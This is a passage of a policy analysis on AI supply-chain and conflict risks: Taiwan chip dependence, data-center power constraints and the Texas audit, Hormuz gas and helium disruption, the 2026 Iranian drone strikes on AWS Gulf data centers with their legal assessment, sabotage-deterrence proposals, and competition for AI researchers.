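American companies behave as if the supply of chips from Taiwan will continue. Jacobs describes closed-door briefings in which security officials warned Apple, AMD and Qualcomm about a Chinese attack or blockade. For years the major technology companies largely left their supply chains in place and moved more production only after the government applied tariffs and direct pressure. Each company may have judged the risk correctly for itself, since a company that buys American chips bears all of the extra cost while much of the benefit goes to the rest of the economy.

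Substitution time depends on how much the United States needs to replace. It could perhaps have processors for about two fifths of its AI demand by the early 2030s, but fewer finished chips if packaging falls behind. According to the Stimson Center commentary, matching Taiwan's concentration of suppliers and skilled workers would take decades. That is much longer than the wait that made seizure worthwhile in the earlier example, but here the seizure would have to come from China, the country most likely to interrupt supply.

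Retaliation would not work in the usual way either. Washington has threatened Taiwan with tariffs to get investment, but Taiwan would not be the one cutting off the chips. Sanctions and technology limits could punish China for a blockade and might persuade it to let ships through. But they could not repair a bombed fab, so they are more useful for deterring an attack than for restoring supply afterward.

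## Electricity and fuel for data centers and chip plants

New fabs in Arizona will add little to America's computing power unless there is enough electricity to run their chips. Large countries generate most of their own electricity, so a foreign government can seldom cut off their supply as it can with chips or refined minerals. Open disputes over electricity have mostly been between residents, developers and regulators in the same country. But Taiwan and South Korea import nearly all their fuel, and in 2026 a war closed one of the main shipping routes for it.

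### Why data centers wait for power

The world as a whole has enough electricity for AI. Data centers used about 415 terawatt-hours in 2024, or 1.5 percent of world consumption, according to IEA's *Energy demand from AI*. (One terawatt-hour would supply about 95,000 American homes for a year.) They used 485 terawatt-hours in 2025, 17 percent more. IEA's *The AI and energy nexus continues to evolve rapidly* projects about 950 in 2030, still only 3 percent of world consumption. A year earlier, IEA's *AI is set to drive surging electricity demand from data centres* had projected 945, slightly more than Japan uses.

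The difficulty is getting the power to one site at every hour of the day. The largest AI data centers each need around a gigawatt, roughly what a nuclear reactor produces. By 2027, a server rack the size of a refrigerator could draw as much power as 65 households at their peak. A site's load can also swing by more than half its capacity within a second, so operators need batteries to protect the grid and their own machines.

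A company can build a data center in two or three years, but new transmission lines take four to eight years in advanced economies. The IEA estimated in 2025 that about a fifth of planned data centers risked delays. Waits for transformers and cables doubled in the three years to 2025, according to Latitude Media's *Global grid congestion puts 20% of data center projects at risk*. A transformer now takes two to three years to arrive and a gas turbine five, according to *The IEA Weighs in*, from the newsletter currentclimatedp.

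Some developers plan to avoid the wait for a grid connection by burning gas on site. Without the grid as a backup, the IEA estimates, they need 30 to 70 percent more generating capacity than the data center uses. A one-gigawatt site would need 1.3 to 1.7 gigawatts of generators, and turbines are among the scarcest equipment. Developers had proposed about 70 gigawatts of on-site power but were building only 5.6 when the IEA counted. On-site gas will help some projects, but most data centers will still need the grid.

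### What the Texas pause covers

About a quarter of America's planned AI construction is in Texas, according to CNN figures cited in *Texas hits brakes on data centers* (Bickerton, 2026). By August 2026, the Electric Reliability Council of Texas (ERCOT), which runs the grid for most of the state, had requests to connect 474 gigawatts of new demand. The state's record peak demand, set that July, was 91 gigawatts, according to *Texas Governor Halts Data Center Grid Connections Pending Audit* (Casper, 2026).

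Data centers accounted for about 90 percent of the requests, or nearly eight times the average power that all the world's data centers used in 2025, so most of these projects will never be built. Modo Energy, a research firm, counted only 25 gigawatts under construction in Texas and another 4.6 with permits, according to Zeitlin's *What a Bluer Texas Means for Energy and Data Centers*.

On August 3 Texas's Republican governor, Greg Abbott, ordered ERCOT and the Public Utility Commission to audit every data center seeking a connection "before any additional data centers are approved to move forward". Abbott's letter (2026) sets no end date or minimum size, and it requires the regulators to deny a connection to any project that fails to comply. Gibson Dunn's *What Governor Abbott's Data Center Audit Directive Means for ERCOT* (2026) describes how ERCOT planned to apply the order, and Jacobs's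 *Texas hits pause on 1,800 data center projects* lists some of the exemptions.

| Data center | Effect of the August order |
|---|---|
| Already connected to the grid | None |
| Seeking 75 megawatts or more | No approval during the audit, and ERCOT suspends its studies of the project |
| Seeking 25 to 75 megawatts | No approval during the audit, and the developer must answer ERCOT's questions |
| Outside ERCOT's territory, as in El Paso | None |
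| Running entirely on its own power | None |

The order delays projects without banning them, and Gibson Dunn says it is not a moratorium. ERCOT kept its deadline of April 9, 2027, for the results of its first joint study of large projects, but warned that it might need more time. The research firm BNEF estimated that the audit might hold up 49.8 gigawatts of data center load and cost projects as much as $15 billion (Patel, 2026, *Texas Audit Could Delay 49.8 GW of Data Center Load*).

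Abbott separately halted environmental permits on September 21, according to Mondaq's *Texas Governor Directs A Halt On Data Center Permitting* (2026). Regulators resumed those permits in mid-November, after ERCOT finished collecting information on how the projects would affect their neighbors (La Nación's *Texas regulators are resuming environmental permits for data centers*). The pause on grid connections continued. ERCOT planned to finish the audit by December 10 and present it to the commission a week later, according to KEDT's *ERCOT asks data centers to publicly disclose energy, water usage* (2026).

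Abbott gave grid stability as his main reason. He also cited the industry's poor response to an earlier state survey, which only 28 of 377 companies had answered. He was also facing an election in a state where 79 percent of likely voters wanted limits on the number of data centers, according to a poll in CNA's *Texas data centers face uncertain future after Hinojosa wins governor's race*. He lost in November to Gina Hinojosa, a Democrat who had promised to stop all new approvals until the legislature passes laws to protect residents. She takes office on January 19, 2027, and the legislative session runs until May, so her moratorium could add several months to the delay, though it may spare projects that already have permits.

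Other places besides Texas are pausing data centers. New York began a year-long halt in July, according to IBTimes UK's *Texas 'AI Epicentre' Pauses Data Center Connections*, and the board of Loudoun County in northern Virginia voted in September to pause new applications. But the Trump administration treats data centers as a national priority (The Korea Times' *Texas governor-elect says state will have laws to shield citizens* (2026)).

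These conflicts are about electricity bills, water, noise and who decides what gets built. Unlike states competing for chips, the people involved have courts, regulators and elections to settle their disputes. But if Americans keep data centers out of their communities, developers have more reason to build abroad, including in places that are harder to defend.

### China's lead in electricity

China adds power far faster than the United States. By official figures, it built about 430 gigawatts of generating capacity in 2024 and more than 500 in 2025, while the United States added roughly 50 in each year. Solar panels and wind turbines made up most of the Chinese additions, and solar panels and batteries most of the American ones, so a data center can't count on all of this capacity around the clock. Growth in electricity use is a better guide. In 2025, use rose by about 500 terawatt-hours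 in China and around 100 in the United States. China's increase was slightly more than all the world's data centers consumed.

A state with spare power gains the most from each chip it can buy, smuggle or make. Suppose, using invented numbers, that country A has chips to fill 20 gigawatts of data centers but power connections for only 15, while country B has power for 40 gigawatts but chips for only 3. A can run 15 gigawatts and B only 3. Chips for another 10 gigawatts would raise B's total to 13, while 10 more gigawatts of power would add nothing. The same chips would not help A until it built more connections.

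China resembles B, but the United States may be less short of power than A. Zeitlin quotes an analyst at Modo Energy who thinks a chip shortage is a bigger worry for Texas than Hinojosa's moratorium, if she leaves permitted projects alone. The IEA expects high-bandwidth memory to remain scarce until at least the end of 2027, which limits how many new accelerators American companies can plug in.

Electricity can also make up for inefficient chips. Huawei's 2025 CloudMatrix system links 384 of the company's processors. By outside estimates, it computes about 1.7 times as fast as Nvidia's 72-processor Blackwell system but draws almost four times the power, so it uses 2.3 times as much energy per calculation. China would need about 2.3 gigawatts of these systems to match one gigawatt of Nvidia's. The extra 1.3 gigawatts would use about 11 terawatt-hours a year, or about 2 percent of the growth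 in Chinese electricity consumption in 2025. The Financial Times reported in 2025 that some Chinese provinces were cutting power bills by up to half for data centers that used domestic chips.

But those 2.3 gigawatts would have to run about 1.6 million Huawei processors, in place of about 500,000 from Nvidia. SMIC was expected to make an eighth as many processors of a simpler model for Huawei in 2025. Even if its output has tripled since then, SMIC would need more than two years to fill this one data center. Cheap power reduces China's need for efficient chips and makes old or smuggled ones worth running for longer, but it doesn't reduce the number of chips China needs, and using inefficient ones increases that number.

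The effect is the reverse in the United States, where slow grid connections probably make companies more dependent on Taiwan. A company with a fixed grid connection gets the most computing from it by installing the most efficient chips available, which come from TSMC's newest processes.

China's electricity supply seems unlikely to give the United States a reason to attack, even if China suddenly obtained enough chips from its own fabs or through a change in American policy. China could then switch the chips on quickly, while American companies waited for transformers. But in Powell's model, a declining state has reason to attack only when the shift in military power is very large and abrupt, and extra computing power seems unlikely to produce such a shift within a year or two.

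Washington also has better options than fighting. It can keep restricting chip exports, which costs far less, and it can build more power infrastructure. China probably won't match leading-edge chip production in volume until the early 2030s, and a transmission line begun in 2027 would be ready between 2031 and 2035. Satellites can also easily spot power plants and data centers, so the United States would have years of warning. China's electricity lead therefore gives Washington a good reason to keep its chip controls but a poor reason to attack. Washington doesn't object to every country with more energy than chips. It gives the United Arab Emirates, which has plenty of gas and makes no advanced chips, easier license terms than it gives most of Southeast Asia.

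### Gas and helium through the Strait of Hormuz

Like data centers, chip plants need a steady supply of power, and TSMC alone uses close to a tenth of Taiwan's electricity. In 2026 the war in Iran tested how well the plants in Taiwan and South Korea could cope with losing a major source of fuel. On February 28, Iranian drones and missiles hit Ras Laffan in Qatar, the world's largest export center for liquefied natural gas. Qatar's state energy company stopped production there within days, and the Strait of Hormuz was effectively closed to Western merchant ships.

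Qatar had supplied roughly a third of Taiwan's liquefied natural gas and about 15 percent of South Korea's. Since gas provides about half of Taiwan's electricity, Qatari gas had generated around a sixth of the island's power. Both countries had to buy replacement cargoes at higher prices. Ships from Australia and the United States could still reach their ports, but a Chinese blockade would stop those ships from reaching Taiwan.

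Helium was harder to replace. Gas plants collect it as a by-product, and Qatar made 63 million of the world's 190 million cubic meters in 2025. Fabs use it to cool wafers and lithography machines, carry reactive chemicals and find leaks in vacuum chambers, according to Tom's Hardware's *The global helium shortage is a direct threat*. Neon could do some of the cooling but might cost 10,000 times as much, a physicist said in Marketplace's *Can chip manufacturers find an alternative to helium?* (2026).

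Taiwan came to depend much more on Qatar in the years before the war. Qatar supplied nearly 88 percent of its imported rare gases, the customs category that includes helium, in 2025, up from 46 percent four years earlier (Hsiao, 2026, *Taiwan's semiconductor sector enters 2026 helium crunch*). South Korea got 64.7 percent of its helium from Qatar. Korean industry officials told The Korea Herald that recycling could cover only about a fifth of demand (*Iran tensions rattle chip supply chains, raise gas risks*). If imports covered the rest, losing Qatar would have left South Korea with a little under half of its usual supply. Samsung and SK hynix had several months of helium in stock, and a new supplier's gas can take months to pass a chipmaker's tests.

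Helium prices rose by 40 to 100 percent in some regions. About 200 special helium containers were stuck in the strait when the war began. Small (2026) predicted in *A Helium Shortage Is About to Hit the Chip Industry* that chipmakers would outbid all other buyers for the remaining supply. Wang (2026) reported in *US becomes top helium source for Taiwan, South Korea and Japan* that by July the United States had become the leading source of helium and similar gases for those three countries. China had temporarily banned exports.

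Chip output probably did not fall. In November, with Qatar's helium still cut off, a chemist who follows the market told Marketplace that she had not heard of any company closing a plant. World shipments of DRAM, much of which comes from South Korea, grew by about 4 percent in the third quarter. TSMC's share of contract chipmaking reached a record in the second quarter, which suggests that its fabs were not shorter of gas or power than their competitors. The shortage may still have slowed the growth of output, and it affected some smaller companies more directly. Polar Semiconductor in Minnesota said that one of its three helium suppliers had limited deliveries.

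The chipmakers got through by using their stocks, paying more and changing suppliers. The title of Wang's later article, *Asian chipmakers' shift to US helium raises concentration risk* (2026), suggests that they may also have replaced their old dependence with one on US helium. For Taiwan and South Korea this is probably a good trade, since the United States already protects them and needs their chips. But the US government sold its own helium reserve in 2024, so it has less to release in an emergency.

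### The four questions for electricity and for fuel

Electricity is a poor target for seizure. An attacker would have to hold the power plants, the lines and the data centers all at once, and could build new ones at home for far less. Damaging a grid is much easier, and the damage would last because new transformers take a long time to arrive. American developers worry about whether they will get power, but the people who might refuse it are their own regulators and neighbors. Finding another supply takes two to eight years if a project waits for equipment and lines, and less if it can move to another state or country. There is usually no foreign supplier to retaliate against, except in equipment. China makes many of the batteries and electronic parts that data centers need, and the United States could answer a cut-off with its own limits on technology.

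**Imported fuel** is easier to capture, at least in part. A navy can seize a gas tanker, but the plants that liquefy the gas are easily damaged. Some analysts expect Qatar to need about five years to regain its lost capacity, so an invader might capture plants that need years of repair. Reopening a strait by force makes more sense than seizing the plants, because it requires protecting ships rather than holding a foreign country.

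Buyers in Taiwan let their dependence on Qatar nearly double before the war, so they clearly expected supply to continue. They took weeks to months to find substitutes, because other exporters had gas and helium to sell and the sea routes to Asia stayed open. Taiwan and South Korea could do little to retaliate against Iran, which had not gone to war over their chips. Outbidding other customers was a cheaper way to keep their fabs running.

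## The strikes on Amazon's data centers in the Gulf, 2026

In the first days of the war in Iran, which also cut off Qatar's gas and helium, Iranian drones damaged data centers in the United Arab Emirates and Bahrain, disabling parts of Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud computing business. AWS rents out computing power and storage to banks, companies and governments, some of which use it to run AI. The drone attacks were the first documented military strikes aimed at commercial data centers, according to *Clouds of war* (2026), an article from the United Nations' disarmament research institute (UNIDIR).

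### What the drones damaged

The United States and Israel began bombing Iran on February 28, 2026, and killed its supreme leader, Ali Khamenei. Iran responded by firing missiles and drones at Israel and the Gulf states that host American forces. It hit airports, hotels, and oil and gas plants as well as military bases, according to The Record's *Iranian drone strikes hit Amazon data centers in Gulf, disrupting cloud services*.

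AWS groups its data centers into regions and divides each region into availability zones with separate power, cooling and network connections. A customer that spreads its work over several zones can keep running if one fails. AWS first said, in a notice quoted by 404 Media, that "objects" had struck one of its three zones in the UAE on the afternoon of Sunday, March 1, and started a fire. A second zone there failed the same day, and one in Bahrain went offline on Monday, The Stack reported. AWS then confirmed that drones had directly hit two of its facilities in the UAE and that another drone had struck near one in Bahrain.

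The strikes disrupted about 60 AWS services. The outages affected the ride-hailing company Careem, two payment firms and several major UAE banks, according to Tom's Hardware's *Iranian drone strikes hit three AWS data centers*. AWS had designed the region to survive the loss of one zone, but not of two at once.

| Date | UAE | Bahrain |
|---|---|---|
| March | Drones disable two of three zones | A nearby strike disables one zone |
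| April | AWS says the region cannot reliably support customers | A second zone fails and the whole region goes offline |
| September 15 | AWS gives up on recovering data held only in one zone, and keeps working on the other two | AWS gives up on recovering data held only in Bahrain |
| Next update due | "In the coming months" | Early 2027 |

AWS warned from the start that repairs would take a long time. It waived all charges in the region for March, worth an estimated $150 million, according to Tech Newsday's *AWS outage in Middle East to last months after drone strike damage*. In its September notices, AWS said that most customers had moved to other regions before the losses became permanent, according to Help Net Security's *Iranian strikes on AWS facilities left customer data beyond recovery* (2026). Customers with copies of their data elsewhere could therefore recover long before Amazon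 could rebuild.

### What Amazon confirmed and what Iran claimed

Amazon has confirmed that drones damaged the data centers. It has not said why Iran might have chosen these sites or whether the American military was using them, so the public account of the motive comes from Iran. The Fars News Agency said Iran had deliberately targeted the Bahrain facility "to identify the role of these centers" in supporting enemy military and intelligence work. Iran's Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps said AWS hosted American military work there, and AWS declined to comment.

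The claim is partly plausible. *Iran's attacks on Amazon data centers in UAE, Bahrain* (Kahn, 2026) reports that the American military uses AWS, including to run Anthropic's AI model Claude for some intelligence work. But American rules normally require cloud companies to keep military data in the United States or on its bases. Moving it to Amazon's Gulf data centers would take special authorization, and researchers quoted by Georgia Tech knew of none. An Air Force contractor said some contractors' data and other non-operational data might have been affected. The Bahrain facility is also the only one of the three that the drones did not hit directly, which leaves some doubt about whether Iran was aiming at it.

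Iran later broadened its threats. On March 31 the Guards named 18 companies, including Nvidia, Microsoft, Google, Boeing and the Emirati AI company G42, and threatened to attack one of their facilities "for every assassination in Iran". The Guards called American technology and AI companies the main element in designing and tracking assassination targets, according to IntelliNews' *IRGC threatens to strike US tech companies in retaliation for assassinations*. In April the Guards claimed to have destroyed Amazon's Bahrain data center. Bahrain's interior ministry confirmed a fire at a company's facility after an Iranian attack but did not name the company, according to Daily Sabah's *Iran strike hits Amazon cloud facility in Bahrain*.

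That month Iran's armed forces also released a video threatening Stargate UAE, a large AI data center under construction near Abu Dhabi. In July the Guards claimed another missile strike on Amazon in Bahrain, which AWS's public notices did not confirm (w.media, *Iran targets Amazon Web Services data center in Bahrain*, 2026). In October Iran's parliament speaker, Mohammad Bagher Ghalibaf, told regional governments and investors to give no money, land or energy to AI companies that help attack Iran. He threatened "enforcement" against any that did, according to AhlulBayt News Agency's *Ghalibaf warns regional governments against aiding AI firms*.

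### Was this a conflict over AI?

The war did not start over AI, and Iran would almost certainly have attacked the Gulf states even if Amazon had never built data centers there. It struck the data centers along with many targets that had nothing to do with computing. RUSI's *Iranian Data Strikes Shake Global Digital Infrastructure* suggests that Iran wanted to restore deterrence by harming America's Gulf allies and depleting their air defenses. It adds that cloud companies also serve armed forces, so striking their data centers could affect military capabilities.

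The evidence does not suggest that Iran was trying to slow American AI development. The damaged sites provided general cloud services, and no one has reported that Amazon or its customers were training leading models there. Iran was more concerned with how its enemies were already using AI. Several news organizations reported that the American military used Claude to help assess intelligence and identify targets in Iran, which gave Iran a military reason to threaten the companies behind such systems.

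The strikes are therefore best described as part of a wider war that reached AI infrastructure, although AI became more central to Iran's threats as the war continued. Ghalibaf's warning comes closest to a dispute over AI itself, because he demanded that other countries deny AI companies the inputs they need. The digital rights group SMEX cites civil society reports that American and Israeli forces also hit at least two data centers in Tehran, one of them reportedly linked to the Guards.

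### How the law of armed conflict treats a data center

The law of armed conflict binds the aggressor and the victim equally, as Just Security explains in its analysis of the strikes. Whether Iran broke this law therefore doesn't depend on who was to blame for the war. An attacker has to satisfy three requirements:

1. The target must be a military objective. It must contribute effectively to military action, and destroying, capturing or disabling it must offer a definite military advantage in the circumstances at the time.
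2. The attack must be proportionate. The harm it can be expected to cause to civilians and their property must not be excessive compared with the concrete and direct military advantage.
3. The attacker must take feasible precautions, such as verifying the target, choosing weapons and timing that reduce civilian harm, and giving a warning if circumstances permit.

These rules appear in a 1977 treaty, Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions. Neither Iran nor the United States has ratified it, but most governments regard its central rules as binding on everyone. Defenders have duties too, including keeping military objectives away from civilians as far as feasible.

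Suppose an army rents a tenth of a data center to analyze drone video, while banks and a hospital use the rest. Even this small share could make the building a military objective. But if the army can switch to another data center within minutes, an attack may give its enemy no definite military advantage, and the harm to the hospital's patients could easily be excessive. Cloud backup systems can thus weaken the legal case for attacking any one site.

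Lawyers disagree about whether the strikes on Amazon's data centers were lawful. Opinio Juris' *AWS in the Cross-Hairs* (2026) calls them likely war crimes, while scholars in The Intercept (2026) stress that data centers can become legitimate targets when a military relies on them. ICT4Peace's *Bombing Clouds* (2026) sees a serious case for treating a data center as a military objective if the center materially supports intelligence or targeting, but it finds too little public evidence that these strikes were lawful.

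The last view seems the most defensible, since outsiders don't know what was running on the servers. Iran's explanation doesn't help its case, because if it attacked the Bahrain facility to find out what role the facility played, it had not verified the target first.

Another dispute is over how to treat buildings that serve both soldiers and civilians. Hathaway, Khan and Revkin point out in *The Dangerous Rise of "Dual-Use" Objects in War* that international law has no "dual-use" category. An object is either a military objective or a strictly protected civilian object, and they warn that the term can obscure this distinction. According to a Just Security primer, an attack on a site can be lawful even if civilians use it, but a remote connection to the military isn't enough to make the site a lawful target.

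Lawyers also disagree about whether data counts as an object. The *Tallinn Manual 2.0* (2017), a guide to how international law applies to cyber operations, reports that most of its experts thought it did not. On that view, an attacker judging whether an attack is proportionate must count damage to a bank's servers but not the loss of the records on them, unless that loss would injure people or damage property. The distinction matters in practice now that some AWS customers have lost data permanently.

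Cloud customers may not know who else has data in the same building. *In the Line of Fire* (Hickey, Glick and colleagues, 2026) discusses how keeping military and civilian data on the same hardware increases the risk of attack. Companies could reduce the danger to civilians by giving military customers separate sites, though those sites would then be clearer targets.

### How power grids compare

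Armed forces have far more experience attacking power grids than data centers. Russia began a sustained missile and drone campaign against Ukraine's grid in October 2022. The next month, one barrage cut all of Ukraine's nuclear plants off from the grid, but operators reconnected them within days. Damage to power plants lasted much longer. In June 2024 President Zelensky said Russian strikes had destroyed 9 gigawatts of generating capacity, half of the previous winter's peak demand.

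| Attack | Effect | Recovery |
|---|---|---|
| Cyberattack on Ukrainian power companies, 2015 | About 225,000 customers lost power | Hours |
| Missile barrage on Ukraine's grid, November 2022 | All nuclear plants disconnected | Days for the nuclear plants, though shortages continued all winter |
| Strikes on Ukrainian power plants, spring 2024 | Much of the country's generating capacity lost | Months to years |
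| Drone strikes on AWS, 2026 | Cloud services lost in two countries | More than six months, with some data lost for good |

An attack on a grid harms almost everyone connected to it, including hospitals and homes, and people can't move their electricity use abroad as AWS customers moved their data. In 2024 the International Criminal Court issued arrest warrants for four senior Russian officials and commanders over strikes on Ukraine's grid. The judges found reasonable grounds to believe that the expected civilian harm was clearly excessive, even where an installation might have been a military objective. The court's reasoning could apply to a data center that many civilians depend on.

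A power cut usually does less lasting damage to AI computing than the loss of a data center, because the chips survive and can restart when electricity returns. A company that loses its accelerators has to buy new ones while memory and chip packaging are scarce.

States have also prepared to disrupt grids without bombing them. In February 2024 American cybersecurity and intelligence agencies reported that a Chinese state-sponsored group known as Volt Typhoon had gained access to the networks of American organizations in energy, water, transport and communications. It had kept access to some of them for at least five years. The agencies were highly confident that the group wanted to be able to disrupt these services in a crisis or war. China denied involvement. The agencies did not report any power cuts, so their findings are evidence of preparation but not of a decision to attack.

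### Threatening sabotage to stop a rival's AI project

Center for AI Safety director Dan Hendrycks, former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, then head of the data company Scale AI, argue in *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) that the threat of such attacks could keep the peace. They call this form of deterrence Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, after the mutual assured destruction of the Cold War. If one state came close to AI powerful enough to dominate the others, its rivals would sabotage the project. They could start covertly, go on to open cyberattacks and finally bomb data centers. A state that expected this would have little reason to race for dominance.

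Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang argue that AI projects are so vulnerable that something like this situation already exists. To make it more stable, they recommend that states make clear how they would escalate, build large data centers away from cities, and consider ways to inspect each other's projects.

The comparison with nuclear deterrence leaves out how much milder a punishment sabotage is than nuclear war. Suppose a state gains 100 if it wins the race and loses 20 if its project is sabotaged. It does better by racing unless the chance of sabotage succeeding is above 100/120, or 83 percent. If the punishment were a nuclear war, with a loss of 1,000, a chance of about 9 percent would be enough to deter it. Sabotage therefore has to be very reliable to deter a state that sees an enormous prize.

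Critics doubt that the threat of sabotage would work as a deterrent. Peter Wildeford and Oscar Delaney, in *Mutual Sabotage of AI Probably Won't Work* (2025), question whether states could see a rival's progress clearly or do more than delay it. Jason Ross Arnold, in *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025), focuses on how hard it is to know when a rival is close. A state might miss a breakthrough that needed little computing power, or attack because of a false alarm. Both problems are serious because a state would have to act before its rival succeeds, when the evidence is likely to be ambiguous.

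Sabotage could also make conflict more frequent because it destroys relatively little. In Powell's model of preventive war, a shift in power of 25 percentage points justifies fighting that destroys a fifth of what is at stake, but a shift of just over 5 points is enough if fighting destroys a twentieth. Sabotage might destroy that little if it stayed limited, but the victim could retaliate and start a much larger conflict.

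Defenders of the proposal can reply that states will be tempted to sabotage dangerous projects anyway, so they should agree on limits first. That is a good reason to hold talks about keeping data centers away from cities and to find ways to check on a rival's progress, but a weaker reason to expect the threats themselves to produce stability.

The Gulf strikes are some evidence for both sides, although Iran wasn't trying to stop an AI project. A few drones disabled large data centers for more than half a year, which supports the claim that they are vulnerable. But customers moved their work elsewhere, as a state with spare data centers might move a training run. The UAE also began looking for ways to make its next data centers harder to hit. If other countries do the same, threats of sabotage will become less reliable.

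### What changed in Gulf AI investment

In late October 2026, companies were still building AI projects worth more than $100 billion across the Gulf without broad work stoppages, despite much higher insurance costs, according to EnterpriseAM's *Gulf champions and Western firms are staying the course on AI infrastructure* (2026). G42's data center division expected the first 200 megawatts of Stargate UAE to open before the end of the year. Washington also expanded the UAE's access to chips during the war, with a July rule that lets G42 and its cloud company, Core42, buy advanced American chips without a license until April 6, 2027 (EnterpriseAM, *A chip deadline and a war*, 2026).

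These projects are weak evidence of continued confidence, because companies had committed much of the money before the war and would lose it by leaving. Microsoft's plan to invest more than $10 billion in the region by 2030, for instance, includes only $2 billion in new commitments. Companies look more cautious about new projects. Pure Data Centre Group paused its planned investments, and a consultant told EnterpriseAM that the boards of several international developers had become more hesitant. American technology companies have said little about what they will do beyond existing plans.

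The clearest change is to the design of the UAE's planned 5-gigawatt AI campus. The UAE had intended to build it on a single site of 26 square kilometers, but will now probably spread most of the capacity across the country, according to The Straits Times' *UAE revises AI data center plan after Iranian attacks, sources say*. Officials are considering air defenses, underground buildings and sites inside mountains for the most sensitive data. G42 says work is going ahead as planned, and the first gigawatt is to stay where it is with extra protection.

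If the data centers are spread out, one successful strike would stop less of the computing, but air defenses would have more places to protect. Either way, the extra cost reduces the advantage of the Gulf's cheap energy. The risk has not passed, since Bahrain was still reporting Iranian attacks in November, according to Gulf News' *Middle East tensions escalate*. If the fighting continues, companies may build more data centers where grid connections are slower but the danger of attack is lower.

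### The four questions applied to the Gulf

Iran needed only drones to damage the data centers, but it could not have seized their computing power in working order. To do that, it would have had to invade the UAE or Bahrain and then run data centers that depend on American chips and software.

Iran also had no chip supply to protect when it damaged the data centers, because American sanctions and export controls already barred it from buying advanced chips. In the earlier numerical example, a state with no supply lost 10 units by launching a limited strike, so the strike was worthwhile if the state valued the harm to its rival at more than 10. Iran's threshold was probably lower than 10, because it was already at war and had drones to spare.

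The buyers in this case were Amazon's customers, who had expected service to continue through any ordinary failure. Those with copies of their data in other regions could move there quickly. Replacing the data centers takes much longer, and more than six months after the first strike, AWS had not given a date for restoring service in Bahrain.

The threat of retaliation did little to restrain Iran because the United States and Israel were already bombing it, and it regarded its own strikes as retaliation. A government at peace would risk starting a war by attacking an American data center, and would probably lose access to American chips if it still bought them. So although Iran damaged Amazon's data centers easily, this is poor evidence that China or another major power would do the same in peacetime.

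## Competition for AI researchers and trade secrets

A country that loses a data center can build another if it still has people who know how to design and train AI systems. Few people do, and each has knowledge that took an employer years to develop. Governments use visas, travel limits and security checks to attract or keep these researchers, and some use spies to copy what the researchers know.

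### Where top researchers train and work

The team behind a leading model can be small. Zegart and Johnston (2025), in *A Deep Peek into DeepSeek AI's Talent*, found only about 200 authors on five papers by DeepSeek, a Chinese company whose low-cost models surprised its American competitors that year. Competition for such people has pushed pay very high. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said in June 2025 that Meta had offered some of his staff $100 million signing bonuses. A Meta executive replied that very few people got offers of that size.

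MacroPolo counted a wider group, people whose papers were accepted at NeurIPS, a major AI conference. It treated them as roughly the top fifth of AI researchers.

| Share of top AI researchers | 2019 | 2022 |
|---|---|---|
| First degree from China | 29 percent | 47 percent |
| First degree from the United States | 20 percent | 18 percent |
| Working in the United States | 59 percent | 42 percent |
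| Working in China | 11 percent | 28 percent |

In 2022 the United States employed more than twice as many of these AI researchers as its colleges had taught, so its lead depended on immigrants, especially from China. China was catching up because it trained more researchers and kept more of them. The count misses people at companies that publish little, which now include most leading American developers.

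More recent evidence suggests that AI researchers already in the United States mostly stay, while fewer new ones arrive. The Carnegie Endowment for International Peace followed 100 leading Chinese AI researchers who worked at American institutions in 2019 and found 87 still at American institutions in 2025. But Stanford HAI's 2026 index reports that the number of AI researchers and developers moving to the United States has fallen 89 percent since 2017, and 80 percent in the last year alone. These figures imply that arrivals had fallen only about 45 percent before that year. The abrupt drop may be partly an error, since such counts can miss recent moves, but arrivals have probably declined.

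China also relies less on researchers trained abroad than it used to. More than half of the researchers named on DeepSeek's papers had never studied or worked outside China, and only about a quarter had spent time at an American institution.

### Visas, fees and travel limits

In September 2025 President Trump imposed a $100,000 fee on new H-1B visas, the main American work visa for skilled foreigners. The order was to last a year unless he extended it. His administration later explained that foreign students already in the United States could switch to an H-1B without paying, so the fee doesn't apply to most people who earn an AI doctorate at an American university. A company that offers millions of dollars in pay can easily afford the fee for others, but it is a bigger burden for universities and start-ups that recruit from abroad. Another rule, in force since February 2026, gives applicants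 with higher salaries a better chance in the annual visa lottery, which should help AI companies.

Limits on students may matter more, because many researchers first come to the United States to study. Since 2020 the United States has barred Chinese graduate students with ties to institutions that support China's military. In May 2025 Secretary of State Marco Rubio said the government would "aggressively revoke" the visas of some Chinese students, including those in critical fields, but President Trump said that summer that he would welcome 600,000 Chinese students. American colleges enrolled 17 percent fewer new foreign students that fall than a year earlier, according to a survey by the Institute of International Education. The survey covered every subject, so the change in AI programs may have been larger or smaller.

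China introduced a K visa in October 2025 for young science and technology graduates, who can apply without a job offer. For years it has also paid scientists to move to China through government "talent plans". The European Union, Britain and Canada all announced funding to recruit foreign researchers in 2025, hoping to attract people who no longer wanted to go to the United States.

Beijing also tries to keep its own experts from leaving. The Wall Street Journal reported in early 2025 that Chinese officials had told leading AI researchers and entrepreneurs to avoid visiting the United States. The officials feared that travelers might reveal secrets or be detained, as a Huawei executive was in Canada at Washington's request in 2018. Some DeepSeek employees reportedly had to hand in their passports.

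Immigration restrictions can move research abroad without reducing it. *How Do Restrictions on High-Skilled Immigration Affect Offshoring?* (Glennon, 2024) studied multinational companies that could not get all the H-1B visas they wanted. For every ten visas they failed to get, they hired about four more people at their foreign offices, mainly in China, India and Canada. An American AI company can likewise open a laboratory in Toronto or London. The United States then keeps some of the benefit but has less control over the laboratory's security.

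### Does security screening drive researchers away?

The Financial Times reported in 2024 that OpenAI and Google were vetting staff and recruits more strictly because of concerns about Chinese spying. Critics say that such checks and the suspicion that comes with them push out the foreign researchers American companies most need.

The best evidence that efforts to protect secrets can drive researchers away comes from the China Initiative, a Justice Department program that looked for Chinese economic espionage from 2018 to 2022. Many of its cases against academics were about undisclosed Chinese funding, and several collapsed. *Caught in the Crossfire* (Xie et al., 2023) found that departures of US-based scientists of Chinese descent rose 75 percent after the program began, and about two thirds of those who left went to China. In a survey of about 1,300 researchers of Chinese descent, 61 percent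 had thought about leaving the United States. The pandemic and rising Chinese research budgets must explain some of the departures. The study also covered all of science, and American salaries give AI researchers a stronger reason to stay.

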